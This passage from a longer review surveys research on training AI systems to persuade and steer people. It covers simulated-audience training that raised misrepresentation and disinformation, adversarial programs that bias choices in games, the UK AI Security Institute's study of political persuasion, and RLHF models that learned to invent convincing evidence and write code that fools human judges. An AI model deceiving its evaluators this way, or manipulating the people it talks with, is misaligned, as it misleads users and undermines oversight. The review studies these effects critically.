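Companies may care more about beating a competitor than about a user's attitude. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained the models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions of the text. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people, who explained what they thought of each version and chose one.

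The researchers then trained the model to write more texts like the one the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's explanations, so it could learn which parts of a pitch had worked. The researchers trained on 1,024 items per task and tested on 1,024 others, comparing trained and untrained models head to head. They then used GPT-4o to check the texts for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

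| Task and type of harm | Model | Win rate after training | Harmful texts before | Harmful texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
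| Elections: populism | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten rows, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain". They count populism as a harm because it can oversimplify issues and divide people, but acknowledge that it can also express genuine public feeling.

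The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was because it combines results from different training methods and models. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that produced the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

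Many of the increases also involve few texts. Llama's rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more sales pitches out of 1,024. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only about 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain, so most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing. The strongest result is Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose from about 17 posts to 49. Repeated checks by GPT-4o gave similar numbers, though this doesn't show that another training run would produce the same result.

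The results also depended on how the simulated people were described. El and Zou first gave them short biographies, then repeated the experiment with only facts such as age, sex, education and income. On average, populism and misrepresentation again increased, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. A company's assessment of the risks could therefore depend on how it describes its simulated customers.

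### How well simulated people match real ones

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one written after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is too far above 50% to attribute to chance. The win rate with simulated customers was very close, at 55.9%.

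This is direct evidence that training on simulated people can make text more appealing to real people. It covers only one model and one task, and participants stated a preference without spending money. It also doesn't show that participants liked the false claims, since few of the descriptions contained any.

Han and colleagues had human experts read 100 conversations and judge the simulated target's final attitude on the five-point scale. The experts' judgments matched the target's own report 78% of the time, which suggests that its reported attitudes usually fit what it wrote. The researchers did not measure whether the arguments changed the experts' own attitudes.

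El and Zou also cite an analysis by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4's predictions of the results of 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. A high correlation means that a model ranks effects well, but it can still get their size wrong. If it predicted every effect at twice its real size, the correlation would be perfect. El and Zou cite other researchers who warn that language models can misrepresent human behaviour and make members of a group seem too alike.

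Errors in a simulated person also matter more in training than in prediction, because the adviser can learn to exploit them, just as it can exploit errors in a reward model. The risk is greater when the adviser and the simulated person are similar models. In three of the four settings used by Williams and colleagues, the simulated user was the same Llama model that the chatbot started from, so the chatbot may have learned partly what Llama responds to favorably. Koster and colleagues reduced the problem of exploitable errors for their referee by updating the virtual players with new records of human play.

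Real people can also check claims and live with the consequences of bad advice. El and Zou suggest that training on real feedback might produce less misinformation if people penalised invented facts. But someone who clicks thumbs up after a false booking confirmation rewards the lie before he can discover it at the restaurant. The simulation shows that ratings favour lying whenever people give them before they can find out the truth. It can't show how often real users would be deceived or how far they would follow harmful advice, and the human test of sales pitches measured neither.

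## Steering the same person over many rounds

The chatbots in those simulations were given new users after every update and usually had only one or two replies in which to influence each user. Other researchers have built programs that interact with one real person for ten or a hundred rounds and respond to that person's choices. Some of these programs use no words and steer people by controlling when a choice is rewarded, which makes their methods easier to observe than a chatbot's.

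### An opponent trained on a model of the player

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained such programs in three stages:

1. People played a simple game without any steering. The researchers fitted a small neural network to their choices, so that it could predict a player's next choice from the earlier ones.
2. They used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against this network. The adversary earned a reward when the simulated player behaved as the researchers had specified.
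3. The adversary then played against new people. In two of the three games, the network followed each person's choices and passed the adversary a running summary, which it used to pick its next move.

The researchers considered it impractical to train the adversary on live players, because people respond slowly and training needs many samples. For the first game they ran up to 900,000 training iterations, while each person made only 100 choices. The adversary's policy therefore stayed fixed while it played against people. It still adapted to each person by taking their earlier behaviour as input, as a chatbot does when it responds to an objection.

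| Game | People used to fit the network | New people tested | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices on the target square | 50% if players had no preference |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Trust game, adversary maximises its own earnings | 232 | 209 | Significantly higher earnings | Random repayments |
| Trust game, adversary equalises earnings | 232 | 155 | Significantly smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments |

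In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and earned one cent whenever the square they chose carried a prize. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether to put a prize on either square, both or neither. It had to place exactly 25 prizes on each square over the whole game, so it couldn't simply make the target square pay more often. The person is the gambler here, the role the adviser has in the bandit problem, and the adversary controls the prizes.

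To see how the adversary worked, the researchers ran it against the fitted network. The adversary put prizes on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. It often began with a run of prizes on the target square. Once the player had settled there, the adversary used up the other square's prizes while the player wasn't choosing it, and gave the target's prizes less often to save them for later. If the player went back to the other square, the adversary briefly made the target's prizes more frequent again.

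The adversary also exploited players who tended to alternate. Such a player might try the other square, find nothing and return to the target square on the next turn. The adversary put a prize on the other square just after the player had left it. The results the player saw were all genuine, but the adversary had arranged them to give a false picture of the two squares.

*Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of adversaries of this kind, fits an even smaller network to players' behaviour. In the two-square game, the adversary significantly changed only the preference that players drifted towards when their choices earned nothing. This is consistent with the tactic of hiding prizes, which works by controlling which choices earn nothing.

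The adversary did better against the fitted network (76.4%) than against real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people whose data they used to fit the network may have differed from those they tested. They also warn that an adversary can push players into situations that rarely occurred in the original data, where the network predicts poorly. To limit this problem, they kept their networks small, with no more than ten units in any game.

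An adversary's tactics also depended on the model of the player it was trained on. The researchers trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward from each option and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. That adversary steered Q-learners to the target square 73.4% of the time, but steered the network fitted to people there only 58.1% of the time.

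The go/no-go game tests self-control. Over 350 rounds, players press a key when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears in a tenth of the rounds. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the player's responses. Its success is therefore evidence that a fixed plan can exploit a weakness many people share, but not that the adversary adapted to individual players.

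Players in the original data made more mistakes on the rare shape as the game went on, and the adversary placed more of these shapes near the end. It still spread them out, because players can stay alert for a short time. The adversary caused about two extra errors per person. The analysis excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so it may understate the effect if the adversary pushed some players over the limit.

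The trust game has ten rounds. In each, a person receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and decides how many to send to the adversary. The experimenter triples that amount, and the adversary returns none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. When the researchers rewarded the adversary for its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Early on, it repaid up to 75% of very small investments to encourage larger ones. This strategy is close to the best plan in the ten-round trust example, except that the adversary began exploiting people before the end.

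The comparison with random repayments is a weak test of steering. A program that picks each of the five repayments equally often returns half of the money on average, so another program could earn more just by keeping a larger share of the same investments. Comparing the adversary with a simple rule, such as always returning a third, would better show how much it gained by building trust.

The adversary rewarded for equal earnings also built trust by making high repayments early in the game, but it did so to encourage larger investments, which allowed it to make earnings more equal. If a person invests ten units, the adversary receives 30 and can return ten, which leaves both with 20. If the person invests only four, they keep 16 and the adversary receives 12, so no repayment can make that round equal.

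### A competition to bias choices

The two-square game came from a competition for research teams, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They wanted to compare two ways of influencing people. Choice architecture uses psychological rules of thumb. For example, an architect might put all the target square's prizes at the start because first impressions tend to last. Choice engineering uses a mathematical model of how people choose, and searches for the schedule of prizes that would bias the model's choices most toward the target square. With 25 prizes on each square over 100 rounds, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules.

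Dan and Loewenstein first tried both approaches on a simulated player that used Q-learning. The table shows how often it chose the target square.

| Basis of the schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapted during play |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (early prizes) | 55% | Not reported |
| Correct model of the player | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong model of the player | 53% | 52% |

An engineer with the correct model easily beat the rule of thumb, but one with the wrong model did slightly worse than the rule. Nobody has a fully correct model of a real person, so the simulation doesn't show which approach would work better on people.

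Teams could enter a fixed schedule or a program that adapted to each player, and the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. They planned to assign more participants to the entries that were doing best and drop the others, a standard way to find the best option in a bandit problem. Participants' choices therefore guided the selection among entries, although the entries themselves did not change.

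Two groups have since said their approach won. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes the competition as a test of choice engineering. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule used CATIE, a model that combines average past results, recent trends, inertia and exploration, and that this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

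Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report instead that their program, RaCaS, beat every other entry. They built it on a psychological idea rather than a quantitative model. The 262 people who played against it chose the target square 69.8% of the time.

The two claims probably concern different parts of the competition. RaCaS adapted to each player, while the university's claim appears to concern fixed schedules. The best fixed schedule reached about 65%, judging by the differences that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report between it and RaCaS. In *Behind RaCaS*, a member of the team writes that the team's own best fixed schedule, also based on rules of thumb, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner.

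If the winning fixed schedule was the one based on CATIE, the model-based schedule beat the best intuitive one by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. RaCaS beat both by about five points. The competition is therefore good evidence that people can be steered in this game, but only weak evidence that schedules designed with mathematical models work better than a clever rule of thumb.

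RaCaS relies on people's attraction to patterns. It begins by placing prizes only on the target square, in a repeating sequence. As long as the player keeps choosing that square, the gaps between prizes grow in predictable steps, up to four rounds. A player who tries the other square usually finds nothing, and the pattern stops until the player commits to the target square again. RaCaS places the other square's prizes when the player seems absorbed in the pattern, and leaves any remaining ones until the end.

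The team got the idea while testing fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team then adjusted the program in further internal tests. The designers themselves were learning from people's responses, though informally and from a small group.

Following the pattern could cost players money. Those who chose the target square 40% to 60% of the time found an average of 28 prizes. The others found 24.6, about the same as the 25 expected from choosing at random. This comparison doesn't prove that the bias caused the loss, but a player who stays on one square misses the prizes on the other.

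RaCaS and the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained played the same game under the same limit on prizes. The trained adversary reached 70% and the hand-built RaCaS reached 69.8%, so reinforcement learning brought no visible advantage, although the participants were different. The best fixed schedule had already moved people about 15 points from an even split, so most of the influence in this game doesn't depend on reacting to the individual.

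### Choosing which review to show

An adviser usually has to influence people through what it tells them about a choice, because it can't control when the choice will pay off. *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of influence in a game about hotels. One player, the expert, acts as a travel agent and sees seven real guest reviews of a hotel with their scores out of ten. The expert sends one review, without its score, to the other player, who then chooses to go to the hotel or stay at home. The pair play ten rounds, each with a different hotel.

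If the target accepts, the expert earns a point and the target receives one of the hotel's seven scores, drawn at random, minus 8. Accepting therefore gains the target points on average only when the hotel's scores average above 8. Both players see the result after each round. If the expert always sends the most flattering review, the target may accept at first but then stop trusting him.

In *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games*, Raifer, Rotman and colleagues (2021) built an automatic expert for this game. They trained two neural networks on 408 games that people had played with each other. One predicts whether the target will accept a hotel after reading a given review, and the other estimates how many more hotels the target will accept in later rounds.

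The expert combines these predictions using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. In each round, it treats the seven reviews as possible moves and simulates how the rest of the game might go after each one. It runs more simulations on the promising reviews but still tries the others. After at most 90 seconds, it sends the review with the best expected total. It can therefore give up some chance of acceptance now for a better chance later.

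The researchers tested the first network on 101 further games, with new people and new hotels. It correctly predicted 82.4% of people's choices. Always predicting acceptance would have been right about 72% of the time, based on the acceptance rate in the earlier games. Predicting the rest of the game was harder, and the second network predicted the exact number of later acceptances only 38.9% of the time.

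The researchers then compared their expert with simpler ones, first on simulated targets and then on real people. The table shows the average number of hotels accepted out of ten.

| Target | Automatic expert | Always the highest-scored review | Always the median review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, using the expert's own prediction network | 7.12 | 6.77 | 6.46 |
| Simulated, using a different network | 7.04 | 7.82 | 6.85 |
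| Average of all six simulated targets | 7.02 | 6.89 | 6.45 |
| Real people | 7.44 | 8.03 | Not tested |

The automatic expert had the best average in simulation, but real people accepted more hotels from the expert that sent the highest-scored review. Each expert faced 100 people, so chance may explain part of the gap, but there is no sign that planning helped. In the original experiment, human experts averaged 7.36 with other people.

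The simulations had already shown signs of this. Raifer and colleagues interpret their expert's high average as evidence that it adapts to different targets, but a planner can also score well when its model of the target shares the target's errors. Five of the six simulated targets used the same network that the expert used to plan. The researchers had raised or lowered the probability of acceptance for four of those five by 10 or 20 percentage points, but all five still responded to wording in the same way. The simple rule clearly beat the expert against the one target built on a different network, as it later did with people.

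Raifer and colleagues also compared the two experts using only people who had accepted at most eight hotels, and found them about equal, at 6.51 and 6.60. This doesn't show that the automatic expert was as persuasive as the simple rule. The experts were trying to increase acceptance, so the comparison leaves out many of the people whom the simple rule had persuaded most successfully.

The automatic expert did do better on the four hotels that targets should have declined, whose scores averaged 8 or less. In simulated games, 92.5% of the reviews it chose for low-scoring hotels praised the location, and about half praised access to the metro. For high-scoring hotels, it most often chose praise for the staff. Real guests had written all the reviews, so the expert could steer a target towards a low-scoring hotel without inventing any claims.

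Targets also gained less with the automatic expert, averaging 1.03 points, compared with 2.21 for those who always saw the highest-scored review. Always showing that review happened to serve people fairly well here because the other six hotels averaged more than 8 and were worth accepting. If most of the hotels had been poor, the same rule would have made people lose points whenever it persuaded them to accept.

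Constant flattery may have succeeded partly because targets had trouble detecting it. They saw a single random score after each round, and a low score could mean that the expert had misled them or that they had been unlucky. Ten rounds give a person little chance to tell the difference, which weakens the penalty for misleading advice.

The automatic expert also had to predict how people would respond to its own choices, using data from games in which human experts had chosen the reviews. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023) addresses this problem, known as off-policy evaluation, in the same kind of game. It uses data gathered with some advisers to estimate how people would respond to a different one.

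### From fixed options to free-form advice

All these programs chose from a short list. The adversary had four possible moves per round in the two-square game and five possible repayments in the trust game, and the hotel expert had seven reviews. A language model can write advice that no one has seen before, and a model of the target would have to predict how the person would respond to it. The hotel expert had difficulty even when comparing seven existing texts. A larger choice of messages gives a program more ways to persuade someone, but it can also include more messages that work only because of errors in the simulated target and would not affect a real person.

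The two-square and trust games are further from advice than the hotel game because the program controls the payments. An adviser recommending a pension fund can't make the fund pay out when the client seems to be losing interest. The referee that Koster and colleagues trained to divide money has the same limitation. The results apply more directly to services that control rewards. *Attractor Inversion* points out that people deal with such services every day, and proposes a way to audit their reward schedules for covert steering.

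The stakes were also tiny. A player in the two-square game could earn at most 50 cents in prizes, so someone who lost three or four cents by following a pattern had little reason to question it. People might examine advice about their savings more carefully, but they would also have to wait much longer to learn whether it was good. Players in these games saw the result of every choice immediately.

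None of the programs learned its policy from the person it was steering. Ten hotel decisions give a program only ten yes-or-no answers, too few to compare even two very different messages reliably. A program that advises someone for ten rounds therefore has to learn mostly from other people, and can use that person's answers mainly to decide which earlier people he resembles.

The hotel expert did this only slightly. Among the five simulated targets that shared its network, it chose higher-scored reviews for those more willing to accept. But the average score of its reviews ranged only from 0.483 for the most reluctant target to 0.491 for the most willing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

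Dezfouli and colleagues describe a procedure that would come closer to training on real responses. If a program fails to produce the desired behaviour in people, researchers could add the new data to the model of the player, retrain the program and test it again. They expect that repeating this cycle will often lead to a program that works, but their experiments stopped after the first round of testing.

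## Language models trained on measured changes of mind

A model that writes its own arguments needs far more evidence about what works than a program that picks from a short list. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities gathered such evidence for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They measured how much tens of thousands of political conversations changed people's opinions, trained models on the results and then tested those models on people.

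The three experiments took place in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100. One example was reaching zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the policy again. People in the control group talked with a model about a non-political subject, such as cats or dogs. The study's total is 76,977 participants because some of the 42,357 individuals took part more than once.

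### Three ways to learn from the conversations

The training data came from the first experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues used some of it for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. They discarded conversations with the weakest models, then predicted each remaining person's final rating from their initial rating, the issue and personal details such as age and political views. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating most exceeded the prediction, and trained on 9,270 of these.

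The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained to predict how persuasive a whole conversation would be from only part of it. The researchers made the training data by cutting 56,283 conversations short after each turn. For each message from the target, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The target saw only the reply that the reward model scored highest. In the combined method, a fine-tuned model wrote the candidates and the reward model chose among them.

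Fine-tuning was possible only for the two open models, both versions of Llama 3.1. The table shows how far each model moved opinions, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
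| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | – | 8.1 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), second experiment | 8.6 | – | 8.4 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), third experiment | 8.6 | – | 8.9 | – |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 11.4 | – | 11.5 | – |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 10.5 | – | 11.8 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | – | 9.7 | – |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | – | 12.7 | – |

For the Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points on average. Fine-tuning added only 0.26, which could be due to chance. One possible reason is that each training conversation had only one target, so the best quarter would include many ordinary conversations with people who happened to change their minds. Imitating those would teach a model nothing useful. The reward model learned from both successful and unsuccessful conversations, so these chance results were more likely to average out.

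For the proprietary models, the reward model made no detectable difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The precision-weighted average is 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models wrote more consistent replies, so the reward model had less variation to select from. The third experiment also had more candidates per reply. Its estimate is more precise because it had over four times as many conversations with proprietary models.

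### What the 51% refers to

According to the paper's abstract, post-training (any training after a model's initial training on large amounts of text) boosted persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". The paper doesn't identify the comparison, but the figure matches the smaller Llama model, whose effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points with the reward model. The 51% is therefore an increase relative to the model's original effect, equal to about three points on the opinion scale. The same calculation gives 28% for the larger Llama model and an average of about 6% for the proprietary models.

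Prompting, which requires no training, raised persuasiveness almost as much as the reward model did on the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies did worse than the basic instruction. "Deep canvassing", in which the model draws out the person's views before arguing, lowered the effect by about 1.5 points.

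Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training. Giving the model or the reward model personal information about the target added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point.

The smaller Llama model with the reward model was more persuasive than the larger one without it, although the larger one took about 50 times as much computation to train. The researchers conclude that people with limited resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. However, the smaller model relied on a version of GPT-4o to score its replies, and on a large collection of conversations with paid participants. Someone without such data would have to gather it first.

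OpenAI's own post-training of GPT-4o produced the largest post-training gain. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers believe the two are the same size. OpenAI's methods are not public, so it is unclear which part of the training made the difference, or whether anyone intended it.

The researchers also estimated that the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal information moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who had initially disagreed, they estimated that the best combination moved opinions by 26.1 points.

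These figures all measure stated opinions, and the later petition experiments showed that what changes opinions most may not get people to act.

### More claims and more errors

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

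Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the ability to produce facts almost instantly could make AI more persuasive than elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later tested that comparison.

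However, the number of claims explains little of the reward model's success. In the Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. It may also have selected more relevant claims, or replies that were better in ways a count of claims doesn't measure.

Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50 and counted as accurate. The table shows how persuasion and accuracy changed together.

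| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.3 pp (could be chance) | +4.9 pp |
| Reward model, proprietary models, third experiment | +0.8 pp | −0.3 pp (could be chance) |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |

The results for persuasion training are more mixed than the abstract suggests when it describes the loss of accuracy as systematic. The reward model had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the proprietary models. It lowered the accuracy of the Llama models, but fine-tuning raised their accuracy by more. If the two effects are additive, the combined method made the Llama models both more persuasive and more accurate than before. Training for persuasion therefore risks reducing accuracy, but a trainer may be able to avoid this.

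Instructions to give facts reduced accuracy more. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was given these instructions, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten. A target therefore heard roughly twice as many accurate claims as under other instructions, but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

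Inaccurate claims did not appear to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but persuasion did not increase. This is a weak test, because the instruction changed accuracy so little. Across all conditions, though, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they add more claims. If so, rewarding persuasion increases the number of claims, and errors increase as a by-product.

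### What remained after a month

When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after one month, GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.80 to 3.17 points in one set of conversations (36% remained) and from 8.99 to 3.75 in another (42%). A 200-word message by GPT-4o had a smaller initial effect of 6.05 points, but 3.00 points remained after a month, so conversation had lost most of its advantage over a short text.

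These conversations took place before the persuasion training, so they don't show whether the reward model's extra points last. The reward model also learned only from ratings that people gave immediately after talking to the AI, so it had no basis for scoring a lasting change of mind above one that fades within weeks. Training for lasting effects would mean waiting for the later ratings, which would add a month to each round.

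### One round of training

The feedback in this study came from real people, unlike the ratings in the simulations, but the researchers ran the cycle only once. They trained on conversations from the first experiment and tested the results in the second and third, but did not train a new reward model on the later responses.

They also did not use reinforcement learning to update the persuading model. Fine-tuning changed its parameters, but only by training it to imitate successful conversations. The reward model affected which reply the target saw, not the persuading model itself.

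This kind of selection is weaker than repeated training because it can only choose from what the model already writes. Suppose one reply in a thousand uses a tactic that the reward model always scores highest. If the reward model chooses from 12 candidates, targets will see the tactic in only about 1.2% of replies, because that is how often at least one candidate contains it. If developers trained the model to write like the selected replies and then selected from 12 candidates again, the share would rise to about 13%. Another round of training and selection would raise it to 82%. A real model would copy the selected replies less perfectly, but repeated training can still make a rare tactic common.

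The design also limited selection because all the candidates for a reply followed the same randomly assigned strategy. The reward model could not switch from a story to a list of facts when facts would have worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore consider their result a lower bound on what such a reward model could achieve.

Stronger training would also make the reward model's mistakes matter more. If the reward model slightly overrates statistics, choosing among 12 ordinary replies does little harm. But reinforcement learning could train the language model to write replies so full of numbers that people stop reading them. The predicted effect would keep rising while the real effect fell, and developers would discover this only by testing the language model on people.

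*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites two similar failures. A summarising model raised its score on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries, and a chatbot exploited a reward model by writing long answers of lower quality. People can easily spot a summary that makes no sense, but they are much less likely to notice a problem when they make the same mistakes as the reward model.

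### Training for approval

Wen and colleagues tested this second possibility with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments. They trained small models (seven billion parameters) on two tasks that have correct answers.

In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. One version used a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments. Another used a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. In the second task, the model wrote a computer program. It earned a reward if the program passed the two simplest tests, because human judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

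The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
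|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for arguments | +6.0 pp | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 pp | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 pp | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more correct after training, even though judges approved them more often. The paper's abstract reports that approval of wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programming, but these are differences in percentage points. In the first row, judges ended up making more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

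The question-answering models invented evidence both before and after training, but before training some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more believable, and the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the judges thought of. In one example, its program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. A program from before training had passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to recognise as wrong.

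Nobody had told these models to mislead anyone. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled judges far less often. This suggests the reward was the cause. The judges spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the others, or slightly more, so they had not become careless.

The experiment's three-minute limit was too short for reading the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The programming result comes from ten judges and is only just statistically significant. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current chatbots. But whatever the model's size, people's approval rewards convincing wrong answers as well as correct ones if people can't tell them apart in the time they have.

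Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which the *Science* study did not. The rewards came from older human judgments or, for programming, from software, so the models never learned from the judges who evaluated them. As in the *Science* study, real people tested the models after a single round of training.

### Later attempts

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested several kinds of training separately. They began with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it in three stages:

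1. They trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, because it would otherwise refuse some requests to write persuasively.
2. They trained it to imitate arguments from a dataset by Anthropic, which also records how much each argument changed readers' ratings.
3. They paired arguments for the same claim and trained the model to prefer the one that had changed ratings more.

They randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to read texts from one of these stages, texts by GPT-4 or neutral texts, on ten political issues. The second stage increased persuasion by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the first. The third added 0.03, which was not statistically significant, and GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than the neutral texts.

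The apparent advantage of imitation over feedback here, the reverse of the *Science* result, may reflect the different models the two studies started from. The Llama models in *Science* had already learned to hold ordinary conversations before the researchers fine-tuned them, while the second stage here improved a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites. Dalmiere and colleagues also do not describe selecting the more persuasive arguments for that stage, so the model may have improved simply because it learned to write arguments.

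The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from the third stage, the one that used measured changes of mind. With about 167 people per group, the result is consistent with a gain of up to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment may also have been poor at detecting persuasion in general, because GPT-4 surprisingly failed to beat a neutral text, while a single message from GPT-4o moved opinions by six points in the *Science* study.

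Other researchers have trained the persuader itself with reinforcement learning, but with simulated targets. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a three-billion-parameter Llama model that became more persuasive to the language model it trained against and to two other language models. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a system that selects strategies for seeking charitable donations. Its reward includes a penalty when the target goes back on a commitment, which could discourage the system from pushing for promises that people soon regret.

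More detailed feedback from real people is also becoming available. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) analyses 255 four-turn conversations with GPT-5 in which people reported their beliefs before, during and after the conversation. Beliefs changed in different ways between the first and last ratings, and comparing only those two ratings would hide the differences. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on these reports. A trainer could use them to reward individual turns, as Han and colleagues did with a simulated target, though people who have to state their opinion after every turn may respond differently from those who simply talk.

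## Can human advisers catch up when they get feedback?

Human advisers also learn from how people respond. A street fundraiser hears yes or no many times a day, and a competitive debater finds out after each round who won. Leib and colleagues therefore wanted the human advisers in their proposed test to get the same feedback as the algorithm. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closest to giving human advisers such feedback in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (later retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They set AI models against laypeople, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They also showed the debaters how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and let them try again.

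### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

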